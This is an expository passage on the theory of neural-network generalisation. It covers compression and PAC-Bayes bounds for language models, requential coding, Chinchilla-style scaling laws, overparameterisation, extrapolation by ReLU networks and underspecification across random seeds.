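A code for predictors gives a better prior. Let L(h) be the description length of a predictor h, meaning the length in bits of its codeword. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1, so we can set P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), and log 1/P(h) is then L(h)·ln 2. The ideal description length is the Kolmogorov complexity of h. The size of any file that reproduces the network is an upper limit on that, apart from a few bits to mark where the file ends. The program that unpacks the file adds nothing if we fix it before seeing the data.

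For error rates, Δ = 1, and the penalty is below 1 only if the description takes less than about 2.9 bits per training example. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the limit is 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment takes 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, which gives a useless penalty of 19. A description of 10,000 bits would limit the gap to 26 percentage points.

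Unlike the VC dimension, the description length can distinguish real labels from random ones. Running a network on the training images recovers the labels it fits, so for almost all random labellings, the description of a network that fits all 50,000 must contain their 166,000 bits. The penalty is then at least 1.07, above the true gap of 0.90. Real labels follow patterns, so a network can fit them with a much shorter description. L(h)/n therefore replaces the ratio k/n of classical theory, and it can be small even when k is far larger than n.

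### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one predictor to a distribution Q over predictors, where Q may depend on the data. They bound the average loss of a predictor drawn at random from Q. The penalty contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how much Q differs from the prior P, in place of log 1/P(h).

Suppose the prior makes 256 values of a weight equally likely. Specifying one value then adds 8 bits to the penalty. If 16 values work equally well, Q can spread evenly over them, and the penalty falls to 8 − 4 = 4 bits. If all 256 work equally well, the weight adds nothing to the penalty. The redundant weights of singular models therefore need not worsen the bound.

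A similar saving is possible for a single network. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, add up the prior probabilities of all versions of a network that have the same loss on every input. In their smallest example, two of three equally likely networks behave identically. Specifying either one takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, while specifying their shared behaviour takes log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits. The prior then applies to behaviours rather than weights, as in the earlier guess-and-check bound, where the penalty was log(1/p).

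### The first useful bounds for networks

A bound is called vacuous if it is no better than one that holds for every predictor, such as an error of at most 100 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network in 2017, according to Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They started from a network trained on a two-class version of MNIST and searched for a distribution Q that covered a large volume of low-loss weights around it. Their bound on the error of a network drawn from Q was 16.1 per cent.

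*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained bounds for much larger networks by compressing them after training. Its upper bound on the ImageNet error was 96.5 per cent, only slightly below the 99.9 per cent error of random guessing. The paper describes its bounds as "far from tight" and estimates that a sharp one would require compressing the network to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size achieved. By the formula above, such a network would have a gap of at most about 26 percentage points.

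Lotfi and colleagues shortened the descriptions further by training only a few numbers. They set the weights to θ = θ₀ + Aw, where θ₀ is the vector of starting weights and A is a fixed random matrix that turns a short vector w into changes to all the weights. A random seed is enough to regenerate θ₀ and A, so the description needs only w. They then rounded the entries of w to a few levels and used shorter codewords for the more common levels. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on the error, in per cent.

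| Data set | 2018 compression bound | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed in advance | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fitted to part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column are tight but explain little about generalisation. They use part of the training data to build the prior and the rest to evaluate the bound. Lotfi and colleagues found that testing the prior's own network on the remaining data gave bounds about as good, so most of the guarantee comes from an ordinary test on held-out data. They therefore consider priors fixed in advance more informative. Wilson cites the 16.6 per cent bound for CIFAR-10 to show how tight the bounds can be, but the 58.2 per cent bound, which uses a fixed prior, is the relevant one for explaining generalisation.

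With such priors, the bounds depended on structure in the data. Shuffling the pixels of the images made the networks harder to compress and the bounds worse. Starting from a network pretrained on other data improved the bounds, because that network can serve as θ₀ without adding to the description. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* applies the same idea to language models trained further with reinforcement learning, where only the change to the pretrained weights must be described.

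The first non-vacuous bounds for language models followed in 2024. They treated each document as one example, because the tokens within a document are not independent. Modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so the bounds required compression by a factor of more than 100, which ruined the models' performance. Later in 2024, a second group of bounds used the number of tokens instead of the number of documents.

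### A bound for language models, term by term

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) improved the token-based approach in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. They keep the text before each training token fixed and imagine redrawing that token from its true distribution. The token-wise gap is the expected loss on the redrawn tokens minus the loss on the original ones, averaged over the training text.

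Take a model with N weights, trained on D tokens from a vocabulary of V. If we round each weight to b bits, the description takes

C = (N/D)·b·ln 2

nats per training token, apart from a negligible term for δ. With high probability, the expected loss of the rounded model, after a slight smoothing of its predictions, exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

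- **C·ln V** depends on the number of weights per token. The factor ln V is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. The corresponding term in the earlier token-based bounds was proportional to √C, which is larger because C is well below 1.
- **Σ√C** depends on the loss variation Σ, which measures how far the losses on individual tokens scatter around the values that the model's own probabilities imply. Text is partly unpredictable, so Σ does not fall to zero.
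- **√(2C)** is the cost of smoothing. Log loss has no upper limit, because a model can give almost no probability to the token that occurs. Mixing in a small share of equal probabilities sets a limit.
- **The quantisation gap** is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

Finzi and colleagues work through an example with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per weight and one weight for every 20 tokens. Under the scaling law in the next section, this ratio of weights to tokens makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Then C = 3 × 0.693/20 = 0.104, which they round up to 1/9. They set both the loss variation and the quantisation gap to 0.1.

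| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C·ln V | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.8 |

If C is not rounded, the total is 1.7. The training loss in such a case is about 2 nats, so the model's expected loss is at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 nats for a model that assigns equal probabilities.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on models from the Pythia family, rounded to 4 bits per weight. The loss variation fell with the number of weights N as 0.27 + 8,337·N^(−0.54), from about 0.75 at 70 million weights to 0.31 at 6.9 billion. The example's value of 0.1 is therefore too low, but using 0.3 would add only 0.06 nats. The quantisation gap also fell. The largest terms, C·ln V and √(2C), stayed the same because the bits per weight and weights per token were fixed. The part of the bound on the gap that shrinks with scale is therefore only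 a fraction of a nat, and much of the improvement in the guaranteed loss comes from the lower training loss. The bound on the gap would fall substantially only if larger models needed fewer bits per weight.

### What rounding can and cannot reveal

Quantisation, which means rounding the weights, is the most familiar evidence that trained networks are redundant. Language models usually train with 16 or 32 bits per weight, and the best quantisation methods reduce this to 4 or fewer with little loss of performance. Urdshals and colleagues used quantisation to relate compressibility to the learning coefficient.

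However, a file of rounded weights still grows in proportion to the number of weights, and it needs at least one bit for each. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that such a file can be much longer than the network's shortest description. Suppose a network with billions of weights trains on only a few examples from a random start. The random seed and the examples are enough to reproduce it, so it has a very short description. Yet its weights typically show no simple pattern, and rounding them too coarsely would change its output.

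Recording the training run avoids this problem. In prequential coding, an older method, the sender and the receiver start with identical networks. The sender encodes each batch of data using the network's current predictions, and then both train on the batch, so the receiver ends up with the data and the trained network. But the code must include every unpredictable detail of the data, and in tests by Qiu and colleagues on models with 100 million weights, it took up more space than the weights at 32 bits each.

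Finzi and colleagues had tried to correct for this by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final model. The remainder grew only roughly as N^0.5, and they expected it to become smaller than the 4-bit weights once a model had 20 to 30 billion of them. But no one could reconstruct the model from this remainder, so it is an estimate and does not give a rigorous bound.

### Requential coding

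Qiu and colleagues found a way to leave out the unpredictable details and still have a valid code. Their method trains a teacher network on real data and compresses a second network, the student.

1. The student starts from an agreed random seed. The teacher has the same architecture and starting weights.
2. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from its own predictions, using random numbers that anyone with the seed can reproduce.
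3. A selection rule compares the two networks' probabilities and accepts one candidate. The rule makes the accepted batch follow the teacher's distribution, as if the teacher had generated it.
4. The code stores the number of the accepted candidate. The student trains on that batch, the teacher trains on more real data, and the process repeats.

A decoder recovers the student by repeating the student's training on the accepted batches, which it regenerates from the stored numbers. This requires neither the teacher nor any real data.

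Each number takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is now the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's. Suppose the student assigns probability 0.5 to each of two possible next words, while the teacher assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. Encoding a particular word using the student's predictions takes 1 bit. Selecting a word that follows the teacher's distribution takes only 0.6·log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4·log₂(0.4/0.5) = 0.029 bits, averaged over a large batch. When the networks agree, selection takes almost no bits, however unpredictable the text is.

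The total for a full training run depends on how much the teacher's and student's predictions differ during training. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, it was close to 1 bit per weight, and this rate fell as models grew. Small GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight according to the earlier estimate, so training seems to leave much of that capacity unused. With 1 bit per weight, a vocabulary of 50,000, Σ = 0.3 and no quantisation gap, Finzi and colleagues' formula bounds the generalisation gap at about 0.7 nats per token. With 4 bits per weight, the bound is 2.1 nats per token.

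Qiu and colleagues compared their bounds with those for a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy, which is better than any real method. At 20 tokens per weight, requential coding still gave better bounds, which improved with scale. For a character-level model with 247 million weights, the bound on the gap was 0.26 nats per character. This corresponds to about one nat per token, since a token covers roughly four characters of English.

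Qiu and colleagues also found that the code needed to reach the smallest model's final loss became shorter as the number of weights rose about a hundredfold. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after fewer selections. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of eight networks, each with 77 million weights, also needed a shorter code to reach a given loss than one such network did. Part of the advantage may come from the extra computation needed to decode a larger model, and Qiu and colleagues think that smaller models could compress further if larger ones helped to encode their data.

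Qiu and colleagues calculated the length of these codes without producing them, which is enough for a bound because the code only has to exist. Finding an acceptable candidate can take about 2^KL attempts per batch, which is impossible for large batches, so they drew batches directly from the teacher instead.

### Guarantees for a copy

Lotfi and colleagues say in their title that their bounds can explain generalisation. One objection is that such bounds usually apply to a modified copy of the network. Finzi and colleagues' theorem applies to a rounded and smoothed model, and Qiu and colleagues' code describes the student, not the teacher or a network trained in the ordinary way. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, argue that a tight bound for the copy need not imply anything about the original.

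Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the compressibility of large networks is itself informative. In addition, many people use quantised language models. Eamaz and Soltanalian's bounds apply to these models as deployed, including the precision of their intermediate calculations, though most of their bounds for complete models are for small ones.

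Sometimes the countable-hypothesis bound is useful only for a modified copy of the trained predictor. The bound holds for all predictors at once, so Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample applies to it. Their linear classifier is right on nearly all new data, but its weights contain the noise of every training point, and no code fixed in advance can describe them briefly enough to give a useful bound. A copy without the noise would have a good bound and would be a surrogate in Negrea and colleagues' sense.

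Than and Phan instead bound the error of unmodified networks. They divide the input space into regions and add to the training error a penalty that depends on how the training points are spread over them. For a large vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2 on ImageNet, they report a bound of 0.3. But in the version they compute, the penalty does not depend on the network. A network that had memorised random labels would get the same penalty, and so a bound far below its true error. The theorem is stated for every trained network, so it cannot be correct as stated.

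### What a short description leaves unexplained

Even for the compressed copy, the guarantee covers only data from the same source as the training data. For language models, it covers only newly drawn next tokens in contexts taken from the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that extending the guarantee to whole new sequences needs further work, and that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its loss on natural text.

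The bounds are also much larger than the gaps they limit. Finzi and colleagues report that when language models are trained for only a few passes through their data, the measured gap is extremely small compared with the other parts of the loss. A bound of 1.8 nats, or even 0.7, rules out severe overfitting but does not predict a gap close to zero.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that a measure that explains generalisation should also change when generalisation does. They trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ widely in difficulty. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure, calculated from the final weights, had nearly the same value for all three. They report that both parts of Lotfi and colleagues' bound fail similar tests. A bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training labels did much better, ranking the three data sets correctly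 and following the fall in error as the training set grew. However, it takes no account of training, so it cannot reflect any benefit from learning features.

Lotfi and colleagues' results with shuffled pixels show that compression bounds can depend on the data. Requential coding also gave a longer code for a model trained on text than for one trained on random strings, which contain nothing to learn. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, their bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, which is consistent with gradual memorisation. But the code cannot get shorter when a model forgets something, so its length may overestimate how much the model still contains.

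The theorem starts from a network that fits its data and has a short description, but it does not explain why training produces such a network. Simplicity bias and the implicit bias of gradient descent are possible reasons, but neither yet predicts how long the code for a large language model will be. Finzi and colleagues concede that their calculation infers low complexity from the training curve without explaining it. A different loss curve would have given a different estimate of the amount of information in the model.

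## Predicting loss from the number of weights

Compression bounds limit how high a language model's loss on new text can be. A much simpler formula predicts the loss itself, often to within a few per cent, from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

R(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

R is the expected log loss per token on new text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) interpret E as the loss that remains however large the model and the data set become, because earlier words rarely determine the next one completely. They interpret the second term as the loss added by using a model too small to represent every pattern in language, and the third as the loss added by training on too little text.

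Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this one to more than 400 language models. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their results suggested that this combination of model size and data was close to the best use of the available computation.

### A prediction for Chinchilla

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and fitted the constants again:

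R = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The original fit was poor because the optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding made it worse. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

For Chinchilla, N = 7 × 10¹⁰ and D = 1.4 × 10¹². The size term is 0.081 nats and the data term is 0.075 nats, so the predicted loss is 1.974 nats. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. The table uses the same constants to compare Chinchilla with two other choices of N and D that require the same amount of computation.

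| Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 221 billion | 0.44 trillion | 2 | 0.055 | 0.115 | 1.986 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 8 billion | 12.25 trillion | 1,530 | 0.173 | 0.034 | 2.024 |

The losses differ little, but even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of computation. With the best ratio of tokens to weights, a model could reach the loss in the first row with about a third less computation.

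### Why the best ratio is nearly constant

If the amount of computation is fixed, making the model 1 per cent larger means training on about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The size term then shrinks by α per cent and the data term grows by β per cent. At the best allocation the two changes cancel:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

If α and β were equal, this would give D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the amount of computation. The fitted exponents differ slightly, so the best ratio falls from about 18 tokens per weight at Chinchilla's budget to about 15 with a thousand times more computation. Each exponent has a standard error of 0.02, so even the direction of this change is uncertain. Twenty tokens per weight is therefore a fair summary of this fit. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published imply about 70 tokens per weight, which is inconsistent with the ratio they used to train Chinchilla.

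Adding weights raises the loss in the classical formula k/(2n) but only lowers it here, and the data term does not depend on N. The size term most closely corresponds to the classical misspecification risk, which shrinks as the family of functions grows. The data term falls more slowly than the classical 1/n, so halving it takes about 6.6 times as many tokens instead of twice as many.

### What has to stay the same

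The constants are specific to one way of building and training models. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) state that their constants apply to one series of model shapes, one data set, one tokeniser (the rule that cuts text into tokens), one optimiser and one tuning procedure, and that a new family of models needs a new fit.

The fitted α depends even on how N is defined. Huang and colleagues obtained α = 0.112 when they left out the embeddings, the weights that represent individual tokens, and α = 0.24 when they included all weights. The two fits were about equally good. The floor E was also poorly determined. Its fitted value was 0.5, the lowest they allowed, and it fell further when they removed the limit. Treating E from such a fit as the true unpredictability of language would be a mistake.

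The scaling law is a regression in which each data point is a whole trained network, and it is not derived from the set of functions a network can compute. It is a small parametric model with five parameters, and it can fail in the ways that the classical assumptions rule out. For example, if every run uses 20 tokens per weight and α = β, the size and data terms merge into (A + B·20^(−α))/N^α, so the runs determine only the sum in the brackets, not A and B separately.

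Real exponents differ slightly, so A and B can be identified, but only barely. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, found that 13 of 24 published sets of runs did not vary the ratio enough to separate the two terms well, though most of the 13 missed the standard by less than a factor of four. In their experiments with models of 5 to 77 million weights, more varied sets of runs gave better predictions for held-out models in 97.3 per cent of comparisons.

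Forecasts far beyond the data are the least reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for constants that fitted each set at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. When these fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this variation arose because the standard procedure's fitting error was 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. But on simulated data, estimates from two fits within 1 per cent of the minimum error still differed by a factor of 75.

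Shorter extrapolations work well. Huang and colleagues fitted their law to models with 60 to 271 million weights, and it predicted the losses of a model with 778 million weights to within 0.3 per cent.

### Revised laws, and laws for repeated data

Their law also combines the two terms differently. If X is the size term and Y is the data term, the loss above the floor is (X^q + Y^q)^(1/q), which is the Chinchilla formula when q = 1. Huang and colleagues found q ≈ 3.7, and fixing q at 1 made the error about three times as large. With q = 3.7, terms of 3 and 1 combine to about 3.01 instead of 4, so the loss above the floor depends almost entirely on whichever is scarcer, model size or data.

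*Skaling* (2026) proposes an equivalent form. On one large set of runs, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting the loss of larger models, and less than half when predicting the loss after longer training. The two formulas were almost equally accurate for the most distant predictions.

Both the original law and *Skaling* treat every token as new, but developers often train on their best text several times. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a now common correction that replaces D with an effective number of tokens, to which each further pass adds less. In Huang and colleagues' fits for a model with 134 million weights, four passes over the same text were equivalent to one pass over between 3.0 and 3.9 times as much fresh text.

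Under this correction, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and found that the loss eventually rises, and rises sooner for larger models. They kept the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty. Its simplest version is

P · r · N/U,

where U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of passes after the first, and P is a fitted constant. The ratio of parameters to examples, which drives the classical formula, thus reappears once a model rereads its data. On a single pass the penalty is zero.

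This changes the advice on how to use scarce text. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed budget, the best choice under a fuller version of Lovelace and colleagues' law was 2.2 billion weights and three passes, compared with 950 million weights and seven passes under the older correction. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller. They also found that weight decay ten times stronger than usual lowered P by about 70 per cent, so the amount by which surplus weights raise the loss depends on the training method as well as on their number.

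Huang and colleagues saw no overfitting in up to four passes, but they had at least 12.5 distinct tokens per weight. The example above had less than one.

### Where the power law comes from

Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion as simple regularities in measurements. They list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems. Several explanations for them exist, and they predict different exponents.

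Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) offer one explanation, based on geometry, in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. They suppose that the data vary along only d directions. A network with more weights or more data can divide this d-dimensional space into smaller regions, but halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many regions. The exponent of the power law is therefore proportional to 1/d, and is about 4/d for networks that approximate the target with linear pieces. Networks trained to imitate another network on inputs of known dimension followed this rule, but the relationship was less clear for real images. The explanation is also hard to apply to text, because sequences of separate tokens do not obviously form a smooth space. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power laws in models trained on random walks on graphs, where the same difficulty arises.

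*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurable properties of text to predict how fast loss falls with more training data. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−b), and the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−g) when the model can use n earlier tokens. With D training tokens, sampling noise hides correlations weaker than about 1/√D, so the model can use roughly D^(1/(2b)) earlier tokens. Substituting this into the second property gives a data exponent of g/(2b).

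The theory has no constants to adjust and predicts an exponent of 0.185 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both values agreed with the measured losses of small transformers over most of the range tested. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, so the theory remains untested at the scale of current models. The exponent in the refitted Chinchilla law is at least twice as large as either prediction.

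A rival view is that details of the data barely affect the exponents. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of the way networks turn scores into probabilities. They also argue that it falls in inverse proportion to a network's width, because features that share dimensions interfere less, and to its depth, because the errors of similar layers average out. The number of weights, N, is proportional to width squared times depth. If width and depth grow in proportion to each other, each is proportional to N^(1/3), so the size exponent is 1/3. The data exponent is also 1/3 if training time is proportional to the number of tokens.

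The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are close to this. Liu and Gore suggest that language statistics may govern early training and their own mechanism later training. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Huang and colleagues could more than double an exponent by counting the weights differently, so we cannot yet use these measurements to choose between the theories.

### Whether language models are overparameterised

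A model is overparameterised if it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for every weight, which suggests it was not overparameterised. But if each document counts as one data point, as in the first bounds for language models, then according to Finzi and colleagues the weights outnumber the data by a factor of hundreds.

Guarantees that require independent examples should count documents. An exact fit, however, requires the model to reproduce every token, so its weights must store the information in the text that general patterns can't predict. If the refitted E is a rough guide, this is 1.82 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. At 20 tokens per weight, each weight would have to store about 52 bits, compared with the 3.6 bits per weight that small models stored in the earlier experiments.

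On these figures, the dividing line is about 1.4 tokens per weight. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher, two large pre-Chinchilla models, were trained on between one and two tokens per weight, close to that line. Today's models are far above it. Huang and colleagues collected the figures for 257 base models (models before any further training, for example as chatbots) from their developers' reports.

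| Type and size of model | Median training tokens per weight |
|---|---|
| Dense, below 1 billion weights | about 6,800 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture of experts | 1,640 per active weight |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture of experts uses only some of them. Developers train on far more than 20 tokens per weight because a smaller model is cheaper to run, as in the last row of the earlier table. The ratio can vary widely within one family. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian-first language models, describes training five sizes on the same 131 billion tokens, which gave 791 tokens per weight for the smallest and 22 for the largest.

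Large language models have fewer weights than the number of tokens they are first trained on, so they are not overparameterised for that text. The same model can be heavily overparameterised for a few thousand examples used to adapt it later. The classical formula still does not apply to the initial training, because the normal approximation behind it requires k²/n to be small, where k is the number of weights and n is the number of tokens. For Chinchilla this ratio is about 3.5 billion. The weights are also still redundant.

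### When the same count means different things

A mixture of experts has two weight counts, the total and the number active for each token. A model that has 600 billion weights, uses 30 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens has 25 tokens per weight by the total count and 500 by the active count. The active count determines most of the computation per token, but the total is a better guide to the model's factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which tested models on 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity, the total count explained 67 per cent of the variation among mixtures of experts and the active count 41 per cent.

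Changing the architecture can also lower the loss a model reaches with a given number of weights. Huang and colleagues tested latent feedback, which passes the network's final internal state for one token into its input for the next. Their law predicts that such a model will reach the same loss as an ordinary transformer with about 1.14 times as many weights. In one comparison with an ordinary model of the same size, it reached the same loss with 41 per cent less distinct text. However, each training token took about 1.2 times as much computation, and using the extra computation to train a larger ordinary transformer would have lowered the loss slightly more.

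In distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token in the text, so a scaling law fitted to ordinary training does not apply to distilled models, even if N and D are the same.

Newer models can match older ones with fewer weights. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) takes the number of weights a reference model would need to match a given model's benchmark scores and divides it by the number the given model has. Among open models released from 2023 onwards, the highest value of this ratio doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a model released a year later could match an older one with about a twelfth of the weights. These figures depend on the benchmarks and the reference model.

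Knowledge of facts has not followed this trend. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which scores models from 0 to 1, the estimated rise in score for models of a given size was 0.0013 a month across 100 open models with known release dates. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the trend would have predicted a rise of about 0.0129 a month. A newer small model can therefore reason as well as an older large one and still know far fewer obscure facts, because a fact such as a founding date cannot be worked out from general patterns and has to take up space in the weights.

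## Predictions on data unlike the training data

The compression bounds apply only under the fourth classical assumption, that new data come from the same source as the training data. People also use models on inputs that the training data did not cover. A classical parametric model can predict well on such inputs if its form is correct.

A dropped stone falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, and g is the only parameter. Suppose we time drops of up to one second and estimate g as 9.8. The formula then predicts a fall of 44.1 metres after three seconds. If the estimate of g is 1 per cent too high, so is the prediction, at three seconds as at one. We can trust this prediction because physics gives a reason to expect the same formula and the same g to hold for longer drops. The data alone give no such reason. For example, air resistance eventually makes the formula wrong, but its effect would hardly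 show in drops of one second.

Adding one ReLU unit to the model gives ½gt² + v·max(0, t − 1). The new term is zero for every drop in the data, so v can take any value without changing the fit. With v = 0 the prediction at three seconds is 44.1 metres, and with v = 10 it is 64.1. More drops of up to one second would not determine v. Changing v alters the predictions beyond one second, whereas rescaling a ReLU unit's weights leaves the function unchanged at every input. A flexible network's output outside the data can change in many ways, and there is usually no physical argument for preferring one.

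### Straight lines outside the data

Training still produces one particular continuation beyond the data. In a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit bends the output at a single point, so the output is a straight line beyond the last bend. Suppose such a network fits the stone's fall perfectly up to one second and has no bends after that. Its predicted distance then grows at a constant 9.8 metres per second, the stone's speed at one second, and reaches 24.5 metres at three seconds. The correct distance is 44.1 metres.

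*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that trained ReLU networks become almost linear a short distance outside the training data. Straight lines fitted to the networks' predictions along directions from the origin explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. The paper also proved that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer in the kernel regime, the slope approaches a constant at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. Such networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

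ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions, but they need more varied data than linear regression does. With d input variables and no noise, linear regression needs d independent examples. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network can learn a linear function everywhere from 2d examples if these consist of d perpendicular input vectors and their negatives. Randomly drawn examples must cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, the networks extrapolated much worse when one input variable was constant or some were always positive.

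Other activation functions extrapolate differently. A tanh network's output levels off, so it would eventually predict that the stone stops in mid-air. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against assuming that the ReLU result carries over to smooth activations such as GELU, which many transformers use. A GELU unit grows linearly on one side and approaches zero on the other, but a network of them diverged on both sides, probably because different units can grow in opposite directions.

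A neural network can extrapolate a nonlinear rule if the nonlinear part is built into its architecture. As with the law of falling bodies, this requires someone to know part of the rule in advance. For example, finding the shortest route through a road network involves repeatedly adding road lengths and taking the smallest total. If the architecture takes the minimum, the neural network only has to learn the additions, which are linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks with suitable built-in steps predicted well on larger graphs than those in training.

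### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A model with the correct formula can still predict poorly on new data if the training data don't determine its parameters. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic with a standard model that has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person is infectious. At first, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. Both β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 give a rate of 0.1 per day, but at the peak about 1.5 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. Gradient descent reached different parameter values depending on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists use other evidence, such as how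 long patients stay infectious, to narrow down the parameters.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training source. These predictors may behave very differently on data from other sources. A separate problem arises when the training data are misleading. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so networks trained on such photographs predict best by using the ink, and they will all tend to have the same fault. Underspecification makes networks trained by the same procedure differ, so researchers can test for it by changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

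McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained transformer language model, and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer. Their accuracy on the standard test was between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. A second test included swaps of subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", and accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The weakest copies seem to have relied on shared words, a shortcut that often works on the training data. On five of the second test's six main categories, though, the copies gave fairly consistent results.

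D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
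| Contrast altered | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

The larger network performed much better on altered images, but its copies still differed far more on some of them than on ordinary ones. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used for the training images than on the standard test. Copies of a network for skin conditions also seemed to vary more within some skin types, but chance could explain most of this, and D'Amour and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

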